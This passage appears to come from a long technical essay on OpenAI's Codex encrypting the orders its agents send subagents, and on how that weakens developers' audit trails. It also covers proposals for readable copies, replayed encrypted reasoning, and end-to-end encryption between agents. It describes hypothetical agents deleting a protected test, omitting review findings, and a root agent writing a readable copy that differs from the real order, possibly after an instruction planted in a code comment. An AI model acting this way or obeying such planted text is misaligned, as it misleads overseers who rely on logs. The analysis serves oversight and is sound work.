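- the changes each subagent made to the code
- the result each subagent finally returned

In an account of how it runs Codex safely in its own offices, OpenAI also describes logs of users' approval decisions, blocked and allowed network connections, and the use of MCP servers, which connect a model to outside tools. OpenAI says the purpose is to "understand and audit what the agent did", and the logs can serve that purpose well.

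The user cannot read the first instructions to a subagent, any follow-up tasks, or the messages that agents send each other during the work. The model's reasoning and the compacted form of a long conversation were already unreadable before June.

*Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting orders is a bigger step than encrypting reasoning, because reasoning stays inside one model's work while an order makes another agent act. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since reasoning also leads to commands. But when an agent works alone, its reasoning first affects something outside the model through a command or a message to the user, and the developer can read both. An order to a subagent already has an effect outside the root agent, and it may lead to several commands.

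A developer might also want to read the orders when nothing has gone wrong. Vaughan gives the example of a team that adjusts `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for Codex, to make the root agent divide work better. The team can no longer read the resulting orders to see whether the change helped. If the root agent copies a database password into an order, a security team cannot tell from the log that the subagent received it.

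In a Hacker News discussion of the change, one commenter found it strange to object to encrypting subagents' instructions when developers already let agents act freely on their machines without reading everything they do. Others answered that they read the logs after a failure. One of them looks for the part of his own prompt that was not explicit enough, rewrites it and runs the job again, but he found that he could not do this for Sol's subagents. Another pointed out that a subtly wrong instruction can lower the quality of the work without causing an obvious failure. The first commenter describes daily habits accurately, but an audit trail is useful mainly on the few occasions when someone has a reason to read it.

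### Encrypted replies in the hosted service

OpenAI's hosted service encrypts more than Codex does and routes messages differently. Its servers carry out the delegation, so an instruction can reach a subagent without passing through the developer's program. If a run continues over several requests, for example because an agent needed one of the developer's tools, the program may have to send its record of the instruction back unchanged, and it then carries ciphertext for OpenAI much as Codex does.

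In OpenAI's sample record of a `spawn_agent` call, only the message is encrypted. The new agent's name and the setting that passes on the whole conversation are readable. In a second sample, a message from `/root/agent_a` back to `/root` is also encrypted. In Codex, however, the developer can read the result a subagent returns when it finishes.

Because the replies are encrypted, the web shop's developer would have trouble noticing that `/root` had left the deleted test out of its review. The service also offers no reasoning summaries in multi-agent mode. The developer can still read tool requests and any text a subagent produces outside its messages, but there may be little of either if the reviewing subagent only read the changes and sent its findings to `/root`.

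Each record's metadata also includes an `agent` field. For a message between agents, this field names the recipient, though a developer could easily take it for the agent that produced the item. The sender is in a separate field, `author`. A program that sorts messages by `agent` alone would therefore file the report from `/root/agent_a` under `/root`.

### The missing test file with encrypted messages

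The web shop's developer has several possible explanations for the deleted test of account locking. With the old log, the developer could have read the cleanup subagent's order and ruled out most of them within a minute. Now that Codex encrypts these messages, the developer has to use the remaining evidence, which is more useful for checking some explanations than others.

| Possible explanation | Readable evidence | What the developer can conclude |
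|---|---|---|
| The root agent deleted the file itself | The session in which the deletion command ran | Confirmed or ruled out |
| The cleanup subagent deleted a whole folder without looking inside | The command, and the files the subagent opened first | Usually confirmed or ruled out |
| The tests subagent told the cleanup subagent that the old tests were obsolete | Whether it sent a message before the deletion | Ruled out if it sent none, otherwise open |
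| The cleanup subagent acted on the developer's own wording | The request, and how much of the conversation the subagent inherited | Ruled out if it inherited nothing, otherwise open |
| The root agent's order was too broad | The deletion itself, and the subagent's final report | Open |
| The root agent's order protected the tests and the subagent ignored it | The deletion itself, and the subagent's final report | Open |

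The table assumes that Codex keeps the settings and addresses of each call readable, because Vaughan reports that it encrypts only the message. Suppose the log shows that the cleanup subagent inherited none of the conversation, received no message from the tests subagent, opened the account-locking test and then deleted it by name. The developer now knows which agent deleted the file and that it did so deliberately. The developer's phrase "remove what we no longer need" could have reached the subagent only through the root agent's order. But the developer still cannot tell whether the root agent gave a careless order or the subagent disobeyed a careful one, because both would produce the same commands.

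Pareekh Jain, an analyst whom Vaughan (2026) quotes, said that because of the change, developers can no longer see whether a failure came from the delegation of the task, poor orchestration or the model's reasoning.

The subagent's final report might read "Deleted the old login files and their tests, as instructed." That would suggest a broad order, but it comes from the agent whose conduct is in question. The developer could also ask the root agent what it told the subagent. The root agent would generate a new answer, which might repeat the order exactly or tidy it up, and the developer would have nothing to compare it with.

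The developer could also run the job again. If the test disappears in eight runs out of ten, the developer learns that the problem is common but not which agent causes it, because each new order is also encrypted. Running the job with Luna would produce orders the developer can read, but Luna is a smaller model and may divide the work differently from Sol.

The developer may not need to know whether the order was careless or the subagent disobeyed it to prevent this particular fault. They could make the tests folder read-only for the cleanup subagent, which would protect the tests from that subagent in either case, and add "never delete a test" to the standing instructions. Knowing the cause matters more when the fault is part of a pattern. If the root agent regularly writes orders that are too broad, a subagent may next delete a configuration file or a backup script, and a rule about tests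 will not protect either. If the cleanup subagent regularly ignores clear limits, better orders will not help, and the developer should restrict its permissions or give the work to another model.

### Reviewing the code change instead

Hyrax points out that a team can still review the code change. This is a strong reply in the login case, because the pull request would show that the account-locking test had been deleted, and a careful reviewer could restore the file before the merge without seeing the agents' messages. Reviewers have always judged code by colleagues whose thoughts and conversations they could not read. Requiring such a review gives a team a protection that does not depend on which company holds a key.

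The review is less effective at finding missing work. In the Lua project, for example, the task that no agent received would not show up as a changed line. From the changes alone, a reviewer would notice the gap only by knowing what the whole program needs. If the orders were readable, the reviewer could compare the parts the root agent handed out with the original request.

Some agent actions also leave no trace in the code. While debugging, a subagent might send customer data to an outside address or change a record in a live database. The commands would be in the Codex log, so the team could discover the action, but not whether the root agent had asked for it. Agents that only review a pull request change no code, so a team that wants to know which findings `/root` left out has no code change to inspect.

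Reviewers also use the explanation for a change to decide how closely to check it. Hyrax notes that a review process that relied on summaries of the model's reasoning can now consult only the finished change. One contributor to a related bug report wrote that without the reasoning, neither the model nor a second model could go back over a session to find where it failed. An order can help reviewers in the same way. If it reads "delete the old tests, the new ones cover the same cases", the reviewer knows which claim to check, and in the web shop's case would find it false. Without the order, the reviewer has to work out that one deleted test, among perhaps dozens of deleted files, still mattered.

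## Why a provider would encrypt these messages, and whether a readable copy can be kept

A readable copy of each order would spare the reviewer that work. Whether OpenAI could supply one without defeating the purpose of the encryption depends on that purpose, and pull request #26210 does not include an explanation. Outsiders have suggested that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training their models on the orders, to hide its models' reasoning or methods of delegation, or to carry information from one request to the next without storing customers' text. *Codex Is Still Open Source* lists two further guesses: that OpenAI wanted to protect the messages from alteration, or to bring Codex into line with its hosted service. These are all hypotheses, and several could be true at once. The best evidence for or against them is how OpenAI built the system.

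### What a competitor could learn from the orders

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A competitor could buy access to Codex, give GPT-5.6 Sol thousands of large programming jobs, and save each request with the orders that the root agent wrote. It could then train its own model to write similar orders for similar requests. Such examples are probably hard to find elsewhere, because programmers rarely write down exactly how they divided a job and what they told each colleague.

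The Decoder considers this motive plausible, noting that people recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its open model GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The suspicion doesn't prove that Zhipu did so, but it explains why OpenAI might worry about distillation.

Encrypting the orders makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. A competitor could still train on the requests, commands and results, which remain readable in Codex. It could also have another model guess each order from what the subagent did. The guesses would be worse than the real orders, because a subagent's commands don't show which instructions it ignored.

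Luna's orders are readable in Codex, which fits the idea that OpenAI encrypts messages to prevent distillation, because Luna is the smallest model and its orders are the least worth copying. But OpenAI encrypts Luna's messages in the hosted service, so they may be readable in Codex only because OpenAI had not moved Luna to the newer protocol there.

Readable orders might also reveal some of the raw reasoning that OpenAI does not show users. A model reasons before it writes an order, and the order can repeat part of that reasoning, for example that the old login module is probably unused but one file still needs checking. OpenAI is less likely to be hiding its methods of delegation, if these are standing instructions, because it publishes the ones it adds to each agent's prompt in the hosted service. It may still want to hide how a trained model applies them to a particular job.

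Anthropic has similar reasons to worry about distillation and also hides its models' raw reasoning. Yet according to Daniel Vaughan's *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, users of Claude Code can see the task each subagent receives. A company worried about distillation therefore does not have to encrypt these tasks, although OpenAI may judge the risk differently.

### Encrypted reasoning and encrypted compaction

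The privacy explanation starts from a technique that OpenAI used well before June. By default, OpenAI stores each response from the Responses API for at least 30 days. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which turns this storage off. Codex does not rely on stored responses for any customer. It resends the conversation with each request, so the server can answer without having kept anything from earlier requests. Bolin calls such requests stateless.

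In stateless operation, the server keeps nothing between requests, so the model can lose its earlier reasoning. Suppose the root agent in the login job reasons at length about which files only the old module uses, then requests a search of the project. Codex runs the search and queries the model again. Unless that query includes the earlier reasoning, the model has the search request but not the reasoning behind it. The developer's machine therefore has to carry the reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI does not want the developer to read it, so the server encrypts it before sending it.

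OpenAI describes encrypted reasoning as a way to continue a conversation when the API does not store responses, and for a time offered it only for that purpose. In July 2025, a developer complained in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the API would not supply encrypted reasoning for responses that OpenAI had stored. The developer wanted a copy partly to resume conversations after 30 days.

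OpenAI uses the same technique to compact long conversations. It says the encrypted item can carry earlier reasoning and the descriptions of tools that a developer added partway through the conversation. When the developer turns storage off, OpenAI keeps no compaction data on its servers. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted block, which customers can keep in their own database but can use only by sending it back to xAI.

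Both the June change and a change to compaction encrypted text that the developer's machine had previously handled in readable form. According to Bolin, users of early versions of Codex typed `/compact`, the model wrote a summary, and Codex put that summary into the new context as an ordinary message. OpenAI later built a separate compaction service, which Bolin calls more efficient, and an encrypted item replaced the readable summary.

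### Why privacy does not fully explain the encryption

Statelessness explains why the developer's machine has to carry the text, but not why the text is hidden from the developer. Codex already sent stateless requests in January 2026, and until June it passed instructions between agents in readable form without OpenAI having to store any customer text. The Decoder suggests that privacy is a simpler motive than preventing distillation and just as plausible, but that probably overstates the case for the privacy motive.

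Messages between agents can also be encrypted when OpenAI stores the customer's data. According to *Agents*, the reference for OpenAI's agent-sessions service, the content that agents exchange can be either plaintext or encrypted. That service keeps its state until the customer deletes it, and OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for it, so encrypting a message there cannot be a way to avoid storing the customer's session. The guide to the hosted multi-agent service also includes a sample program that stores its responses on the server, and OpenAI defines messages between agents as encrypted without making an exception for such programs. The reason may simply be that a single message format for all services is easier to maintain.

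Protecting the messages from alteration would also be a legitimate reason to encrypt them. Without that protection, a malicious program on the developer's machine could rewrite an order between the root agent and the subagent. But authenticated encryption can also prevent undetected changes to text that stays readable. OpenAI could put the order in the associated data, A, which is authenticated but not encrypted, instead of in the plaintext, P.

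Preventing distillation and protecting hidden reasoning both require OpenAI to hide the order from its own customer, whereas privacy and protection from alteration do not. One of the first two is therefore probably part of the explanation, unless OpenAI reused a format it had built for reasoning without much thought about who would want to read the orders. The encryption also has a commercial effect, intended or not, because another company's model cannot decrypt the order and so cannot act as the subagent.

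### Old reasoning in new sessions

If a provider encrypts messages for privacy, the protection depends largely on how it manages its keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green tested this for encrypted reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic and published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). While setting up an agent that used Claude, he had seen an error message that mentioned a signature on the model's thinking, and he wondered why it would be signed.

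Green first altered the encrypted blocks, and both companies' servers rejected every change to the protected parts. In Anthropic's blocks, several fields authenticate one another, so he also could not swap in the same field from another block. OpenAI's blocks appeared to follow Fernet, a public standard for authenticated encryption, although Green calls this partly a guess. The sample block in Bolin's article supports this guess because it begins with `gAAAAAB`, as current Fernet tokens do.

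Green then resent old blocks unchanged, and the servers accepted them later in the same session, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI also accepted a block from a different OpenAI model, while Anthropic's models were less tolerant of this. Most of the reused blocks had no visible effect, so acceptance alone did not prove that the model had read them. But in one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and Green sent the encrypted block to a new session in another account. The model there produced the same number unprompted.

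Green concluded from these results that each company probably encrypts all its customers' reasoning with a single key. If so, a thief who obtained the key could decrypt the reasoning in any customer's logs, including those of customers with zero data retention. Bolin's remark that OpenAI keeps the decryption key for a customer with zero data retention suggests instead that each customer has a separate key. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's server looks up the right key for any block it receives, whoever sends it.

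In either case, the servers did not check whether a block belonged to the account that sent it. A provider could add that check without changing its keys by including the account and session in A when it calls Encrypt(K, N, A, P). If another account then sent the block, the server would build A from that account's details, the result would not match the original A, and decryption would return FAIL.

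Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and the scripts he then sent came too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green found Anthropic's decision reasonable but still advised both companies to stop accepting blocks across sessions and accounts. In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reported that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

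None of these findings shows how OpenAI encrypts messages between agents. OpenAI may use the same key as for reasoning, a key for each account or a new key for each session. The choice of key affects what an audit trail can prove. If OpenAI's server accepted an order from any session, a valid ciphertext in the web shop's log would show that some agent had once written that order, but not that `/root` had written it for this job.

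Green also found that a block's length reveals roughly how much the model reasoned. Unless OpenAI pads its messages to a standard size, the length of an encrypted order similarly reveals roughly how long the original order was. The web shop's developer could then probably tell a one-line order from a page of detailed instructions, which is slight evidence about whether the root agent was careless.

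### Remizov's second field

Remizov did not ask OpenAI to stop encrypting messages for delivery. Daniel Vaughan gives the most detailed description of the proposed alternative, in which a root agent that calls `spawn_agent` would fill in two fields. The first, `message`, would contain the order for the subagent, and OpenAI's server would encrypt it as it does now. The second, a new field called `task_message`, would contain the order in readable form, and Codex would save it in the session history and traces. The actions `send_message` and `followup_task` would have similar fields.

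Codex would reject a call if the readable field was empty, and would limit the combined size of each communication to 8 KiB. If that limit counts the ciphertext in its usual text encoding, which takes up about a third more space than the original, an order could be up to roughly 3,400 characters long. The cleanup order would fit easily, but an order containing a long list of code changes would not.

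Remizov demonstrated the design in his own copy of the Codex source code. It has a setting with three modes: encrypted delivery alone, encrypted delivery with a readable copy, and readable delivery as in the older protocol.

The design's weak point is that the root agent's model writes both texts. Suppose it writes "Remove all files that only the old login uses, including their tests" in `message` and "Remove the old login files" in `task_message`. Codex accepts the call because the readable field is not empty and the two texts are well within the limit. If the cleanup subagent then deletes a test, a developer who reads the log later will blame it for exceeding its instructions, even though it did what the root agent told it to do.

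The two texts could differ without any attempt to deceive, because a model may shorten an instruction when it writes it a second time. Someone could also make them differ on purpose, for example by hiding an instruction in a code comment that `/root` reads, telling it to put a harmless version in the readable field. Codex cannot compare the two texts because it never has the plaintext of `message`.

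Such a copy would still be useful for everyday debugging, where most differences between it and the encrypted message would be small. It would also be better evidence than the root agent's answers to later questions, because the agent writes the copy before anything has gone wrong and so cannot adjust the wording to fit the outcome.

Daniel Vaughan suggests a similar record that developers can keep without OpenAI's help. They add a rule to `AGENTS.md` telling the root agent to write a one-line summary of each task to a file before it creates a subagent. This record has the same weakness as Remizov's field, and Vaughan warns that the model may not always follow the rule.

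### Tying the copy to the order

OpenAI's server has the readable order at the moment it encrypts it, so it can do what Codex cannot. One option is a commitment, a short value that fixes a text without revealing it:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the order, r is a long random string the server picks for this message, and ‖ means the two are joined end to end. H is a hash function of the kind used in digital signatures. The server sends c to Codex with the ciphertext, and Codex saves c in the log.

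A week later, the developer has a readable text that someone claims is the cleanup order. OpenAI supplies r, and the developer hashes r together with the text. With invented and shortened hash values, the check might look like this:

| Text the developer checks | Hash of r and the text | c in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove all files that only the old login uses." | `9f3a…` | `9f3a…` | Same text |
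| "Remove the old login files but keep every test." | `41d7…` | `9f3a…` | Different text |

The random string r stops anyone with the log from finding the order by guessing. Orders are often short and predictable, so without r, someone could hash a few thousand likely orders and check whether any result matches c. OpenAI can keep r secret, for instance inside the encrypted message, until it decides to disclose the order.

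A commitment would therefore be useful even if OpenAI disclosed an order only during an inquiry. OpenAI would have to supply a text and a random string that produce the c in the developer's log, and it could not feasibly find a different text that did. The ciphertext alone gives a weaker guarantee, because with some common methods of authenticated encryption, whoever chooses the keys can prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to a different text under each of two keys.

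OpenAI could combine a commitment with Remizov's second field. If the server supplied r immediately, Codex could hash it with the readable text and refuse to start the subagent unless the result was c. But a model that writes a 500-word order twice may well change a comma, and even that would produce a completely different hash. Codex would then reject many copies with only trivial differences. It would be simpler for the server to copy the text than to have the model write it again, because a program can copy it exactly.

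The developer would still have to trust OpenAI to give the subagent's model the same text it used to compute c. If the server gave the model a different text, the developer's check would still succeed. OpenAI could sign each commitment so that it could not later deny having issued it, but the signature would not show which text the model received. An outside auditor with access to the servers could compare the two texts, at least for a sample of messages.

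Even an exact copy of an order may not show what the subagent was working from after compaction. In the hosted service, OpenAI automatically compacts each subagent's context separately when it grows too long. The subagent then works partly from an encrypted item that the developer cannot read. If the order included "keep every test" and compaction dropped that limit, a subagent that removed a test would look disobedient when compared with the copy, even though it no longer had the full instruction.

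### Four designs for a readable record

Besides Remizov's second field, at least three designs could keep a record. OpenAI's server could return an exact copy of the order beside the ciphertext. OpenAI could keep the copy on its own servers and let the customer's administrators read it. Or the server could encrypt a copy with the customer's public key, so only someone with the matching private key could decrypt it. Remizov could demonstrate the second field in Codex's public code, but the other three need changes on OpenAI's side.

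| Design | Is the copy exact? | Prevents distillation? | Hides reasoning and methods? | Avoids storing customer text at OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second field written by the model | Often, but the developer cannot check | Only weakly | Partly, if the model leaves them out | Yes |
| Exact copy returned by the server | Yes, if the server works as described | No | No | Yes |
| Copy held by OpenAI for administrators | Yes, if the server works as described | Partly, if OpenAI limits access | Partly, if OpenAI limits access | No |
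| Copy encrypted with the customer's key | Yes, if the server works as described | No | No | Yes |

Keeping a readable copy is compatible with encrypting messages for privacy. In three of the four designs, OpenAI can delete the order as soon as it has processed the request, leaving the customer with the only lasting copy. The web shop's machine already holds the developer's request, the code and the output of every command, so the order usually adds little that is more sensitive.

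An order that contains a password is an exception, and the customer's key would help there. The web shop's security team could keep the private key on a separate machine, so that a thief who copied a developer's log would get only ciphertext. The team could then decrypt the cleanup order when someone asked about the missing test. If the team lost the key, it would also lose the readable record. OpenAI already requires large customers who use one form of zero data retention to set up storage they control, so they have some experience with such arrangements.

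Keeping a copy on OpenAI's servers is the only one of these designs that conflicts with zero data retention. The copy is also useful only for as long as OpenAI keeps it. The web shop's developer noticed the missing test after a week, within the 30 days for which OpenAI stores responses by default. If the developer had noticed it after three months, the copy might have been gone.

Keeping a readable copy makes distillation hard to prevent, because the competitor is also a customer. It would turn on the same setting as the web shop, read its own logs and save the orders its agents sent each other. Encrypting the copy with a customer's key would not stop it, since the competitor would hold its own private key. Daniel Vaughan argues that encrypted delivery and a local audit trail can coexist. That is true if OpenAI wants to protect its customers' privacy, but not if it wants to keep the orders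 out of training sets, because every customer's log would contain an exact copy.

Remizov's design is slightly better in this respect because, if the model writes only a short summary in the readable field, a competitor learns less about how it phrases orders and what it was reasoning about. But the developer also learns less, and a summary that leaves out the exact limits of the task is of little use for deciding whether the cleanup subagent exceeded them.

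OpenAI could reduce this conflict by limiting how many orders a customer can read. It would not have to store the orders, because the developer already has the ciphertext and OpenAI has the key. An administrator could submit the encrypted cleanup order and receive the text. If OpenAI allowed 20 such requests a month for each verified organisation, the web shop could investigate its missing test, while a competitor that needed thousands of orders to train a model would get very few. A team that wanted to read every order routinely still could not, and old orders would remain readable only as long as OpenAI kept the keys.

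## End-to-end encryption between agents of different owners

Codex's encryption hides messages from the person the agents work for. When agents belong to different companies, encryption can instead keep the firms that carry their messages from reading them. Suppose the web shop's root agent asks a technical support agent at the company behind its new identity service whether the service locks an account after five wrong passwords. Later, the shop's agent sends a sample of customers' login records to test the move to the service. These messages may pass through a hosting firm, a gateway that filters traffic, and a relay that holds messages while an agent is offline. Neither company has much reason to let those firms read the messages, but each may want proof months later of what the other's agent said.

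### What A2A leaves readable

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a Linux Foundation project now at version 1.0, gives agents from different companies a common way to communicate. According to AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, A2A defines the format of messages and how one agent hands a task to another. Each agent has an Agent Card, a public file that lists its capabilities and network addresses. The shop's agent would read the identity company's card and send its question to an address listed there.

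Chapman (2026) writes in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* that A2A deployments typically use TLS for each network hop and a standard login method to identify the caller. This leaves the plaintext exposed to any gateway between two hops, which can read the customers' login records or change them before sending them on.

The login method also shows only that the identity company's agent was connected. It doesn't give the shop a signed copy of the answer about locked accounts. If the shop wants the login records used only for testing, it has to write that in a contract, which the receiving software does not check when it processes the data.

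Signatures on Agent Cards are optional, and Chapman warns that anyone who controls a web address can publish an unsigned card there in any agent's name.

### How eight agents share a key

*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2023) specifies an internet standard for end-to-end encryption in groups of two to thousands. MLS is designed for messaging apps, but any program with the right keys can be a member, including an agent. The group has to trust the service that confirms which key belongs to which member. It relies on the service that carries the messages only for delivery.

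A group's history is a sequence of epochs. In each epoch, the members share a secret from which they derive the keys for their messages. When an agent joins, leaves or replaces its keys, a member sends a message called a Commit, which starts a new epoch with a new secret. A new member cannot read messages from before it joined, and a removed member cannot read messages sent after its removal. Each agent also signs its messages with its own key, so members cannot impersonate each other even though they share the encryption keys.

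Each new secret has to reach every member, and MLS does this efficiently by arranging the members as the leaves of a binary tree. With eight agents, A to H, the tree has pairs AB, CD, EF and GH, then two groups of four, ABCD and EFGH, and a root above all eight. Every point in the tree has a public key, and only the agents at or below that point know the matching private key. Agent A therefore knows the private keys for A, AB, ABCD and the root, but not those for B, CD or EFGH.

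Suppose A is the shop's agent and wants to replace its keys. It makes a new key pair for itself and picks a random secret, s₀, for AB. It then derives one secret for each higher point on its path:

- s₁ = DeriveSecret(s₀, "path"), for ABCD
- s₂ = DeriveSecret(s₁, "path"), for the root

The derivation works in only one direction, so an agent with s₁ can compute s₂ but not s₀. Agent A now encrypts each secret once:

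| Secret | Encrypted to the public key of | Agents that can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | B | B |
| s₁ | CD | C and D |
| s₂ | EFGH | E, F, G and H |

B computes s₁ and s₂ from s₀, and C and D compute s₂ from s₁. All eight agents then have s₂ and use it to derive the secret for the new epoch. A has made three encryptions, instead of the seven it would have needed to encrypt the new secret separately to each of the other agents.

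A full tree of N agents needs log₂ N encryptions instead of N − 1, so a group of 1,024 needs 10 instead of 1,023. With eight agents, the reduction is trivial compared with the computation needed to run eight language models, and with two agents there is none.

A new group gets the full saving only after some of its members have sent updates. If A created the group and added everyone else, only the points on A's path have keys, so A's next update takes seven encryptions, one for each other member. Once E has sent an update, EFGH has a key and A needs four encryptions. Once C has also sent one, CD has a key and A needs three.

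### After a key is stolen

The tree also lets a group recover from a theft. Suppose someone copied all of A's keys last week. The thief has the old private keys for A, AB, ABCD and the root. But A encrypted the new secrets to B, CD and EFGH, and the thief doesn't have those private keys because A never had them. Once the others have processed A's update, the thief can no longer follow the conversation. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-compromise security.

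It works only if the thief has lost access to A's machine and did not use the stolen keys to send updates in A's name. If the thief did send such updates, the other members have to remove A from the group. If the thief has A's signing key, A also has to replace that key and cancel the old one.

Barnes and colleagues suggest updating keys every few hours or days. A coding agent may finish its job within an hour without ever updating its keys, so recovering from key theft matters mainly for agents that stay in a group for a long time.

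Forward secrecy, which protects earlier messages, matters even in a short job. In MLS, each sender uses a new key for every message, must delete it after use, and cannot compute old keys from the current one.

### SLIM and its routing nodes

AGNTCY built Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM) to carry messages for A2A and similar protocols. SLIM has a network of routing nodes that forward messages, and a software library that each agent's program includes. The library contains the session layer, which handles groups, delivery and encryption. The shop's question would travel as follows:

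1. The shop's agent passes the question to the session layer in its own program.
2. The session layer encrypts the question with MLS and adds a readable header with the sender's and recipient's names.
3. The program sends the message to a routing node.
4. Each node reads the recipient's name and forwards the ciphertext.
5. The session layer in the identity company's program decrypts the question and passes it to the agent.

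Agents register with the SLIM network, so they can receive messages even behind a company firewall. An agent using A2A over ordinary web connections instead needs a server that others can reach directly.

*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues at Cisco, 2026) describes the protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and its latest version is from 2 November. The protocol makes MLS optional for each session. Without MLS, a routing node can read messages even if TLS protects every hop. AGNTCY's announcement of version 1.0 says that MLS encrypts all communication between agents, but in its code samples the developer has to set `enable_mls` to true when creating a session. An auditor who learns that two companies use SLIM therefore still has to check whether they turned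 MLS on.

Whether an agent's identity is verified also depends on configuration. A SLIM name consists of an organisation, a namespace, a service and an identifier for the particular agent. Muscariello and colleagues warn that the identifier is only for routing messages and does not prove who the agent is. The session layer checks the name against a verified identity only if the deployment turns that check on. AGNTCY's introductory example authenticates agents with a shared secret, which cannot distinguish between the agents that hold it. AGNTCY's *Architecture* describes SHADI, a secure program for running agents, which replaces the shared secret with a separate credential for each agent and admits only agents on a list.

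In a SLIM group, one participant acts as moderator and decides who joins or leaves. The routing nodes don't control membership, but the names in the headers are visible to them. A node operator could learn that the shop's login agent exchanged forty messages with the identity company's migration agent on a Sunday night, without being able to read them.

### The Governed Object

SLIM protects a message on its way to the recipient. Chapman's draft also covers what the recipient keeps afterwards. It defines an extension to A2A in which agents exchange Governed Objects, usually inside an MLS session. A Governed Object is a signed envelope that states what its contents are for and when they expire. The identity company's answer might look like this, with invented values:

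| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `version` | 1 |
| `id` | A string that this sender never uses again |
| `issuerDid` | The identity of the company's agent |
| `issuedAt` | 9 November 2026, 10:15 UTC |
| `semantic` | A link that identifies the type of content |
| `payload` | "Accounts lock after five wrong passwords." |
| `governance` | Purpose `migration:advice`, expires after 30 days |
| `signatureAlgorithm` | `ed25519` |
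| `signature` | The signature over the first seven fields |

The agent's identity is a decentralised identifier (DID), which in this design is its public key written as text. Anyone with the object can read the key from `issuerDid` and check the signature offline, even if the identity company has closed. Chapman also requires the agent to sign its MLS messages with the same key, because otherwise an attacker could join a group under another agent's identifier.

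Before the shop's software acts on the answer, it has to make six checks in this order and reject the object if any of them fails:

1. The object has the right structure.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The signer is the group member that sent the message.
4. The object has not expired.
5. The software has not already accepted an object with this `id` from this signer.
6. The purpose is on a list that the shop has set for this kind of work.

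Chapman notes that developers can easily leave out the third check. Without it, a contractor's agent in the group could take a statement that the identity company signed for someone else and send it to the shop as if it were new. The signature would be valid even though the contractor's agent sent the message. The fifth check stops an agent from resending an object that the shop has already accepted, which could trigger a second payment. MLS alone does not prevent this, because a member can resend another member's message within the same epoch.

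Using one key for everything is risky, as Chapman acknowledges, because anyone who steals the key can join groups as the agent and sign statements in its name. The thief could also backdate those statements, because the signer fills in `issuedAt`. Beurdouche and colleagues advise against using the same signing key in several groups, but an agent that keeps one identity under Chapman's draft has to do so.

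### A draft with one implementation

Chapman, who works at a company called Qwixl, wrote the draft proposal alone. Chapman published the first version on 28 July 2026 and the fourth, numbered 03, on 1 August. Later in August, the IETF listed it as an active individual Internet-Draft in the state "I-D Exists". It had no assigned publication stream, which means no IETF working group had adopted it. Chapman wants to publish it as an experimental document rather than a standard. The current version expires on 2 February 2027.

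Chapman reports one open-source implementation, Qwixl's Atom, which runs in a small public network. Atom can sign and check Governed Objects and supports encrypted sessions for pairs and groups. Chapman calls it interoperability-tested, but most of the tests ran between two copies of Atom. Only the tests of compatibility with A2A's older version 0.3 used an outside implementation. The group tests used three agents on one machine.

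Parts of Atom are unfinished. When an agent joins a group, every existing member needs the Commit that starts the new epoch. If only some members receive it, the others cannot decrypt later messages, and Atom can restore the group only by starting a new session.

Chapman also found a security fault by testing Atom with cases written from the draft's text instead of from Atom's behaviour. A sender can limit an object's life with a duration, a fixed end date or both. Atom ignored the duration whenever the object had an end date, so it would keep accepting a one-hour object for years if the sender had also set an end date that far away. The draft now requires the earlier of the two limits to apply. A second team writing its own implementation would probably find more faults of this kind.

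Other companies have designs of their own. Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0*, for example, specifies end-to-end encrypted messages between two agents.

### What each owner can log

The shop's software has to decrypt the identity company's answer before the agent can use it, so the software can also save a readable copy. Beurdouche and colleagues expect many applications to keep messages in readable form. Even with end-to-end encryption, each company can therefore keep a full log of what its agent sent and received, as long as its own software holds the keys. If the shop rents its agent from a platform that manages the keys, it depends on that platform for the log, and the platform can read the messages too.

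Even with a complete log of outside messages, the shop may be unable to read what its own agents told each other. If it runs its agent in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the shop could see from the log that the identity company promised account locking, but not whether `/root` repeated that promise in its order to `/root/cleanup`, because OpenAI encrypts the order.

Carriers have only metadata, so an outside investigator needs a copy of the plaintext from one of the companies.

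Signed objects make such a copy more useful, because the shop cannot invent or alter a statement by the identity company without that company's key. But the shop can leave an embarrassing statement out of its log. MLS numbers each sender's messages, so a member can detect a missed message from a gap in the numbers. The signature does not cover the numbers, however, so the shop could renumber the remaining entries to hide the gap. Comparing the two companies' logs would reveal the omission unless both had left out the same message.

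Logging in plaintext also weakens forward secrecy, because a thief who copies the shop's log can read old messages without decrypting anything. Beurdouche and colleagues advise applications to encrypt stored messages and, if device theft is a serious risk, to delete them as soon as practical, but an auditor would want the shop to keep them.

Chapman's expiry rule conflicts more sharply with keeping evidence. A recipient must delete an object's contents when they expire, unless a separate legal duty requires keeping them. This makes sense for customers' login records. But the identity company could also put a one-hour expiry on its promise about account locking, and a shop that followed the rule would delete its proof long before anyone noticed the missing test. Companies that want lasting evidence from each other need to agree on long expiry times for promises, whatever limits they set for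 personal data.

### Adding an auditor or depositing keys

If neither company trusts the other's log, they can add an auditor to the MLS group. The auditor's software would receive and decrypt every message sent after it joined, but none sent earlier. In the group of eight, the tree would grow by one level, and A's next update would need four encryptions instead of three. MLS shows every member who else is in the group, so the agents' software could detect that an auditor had been added.

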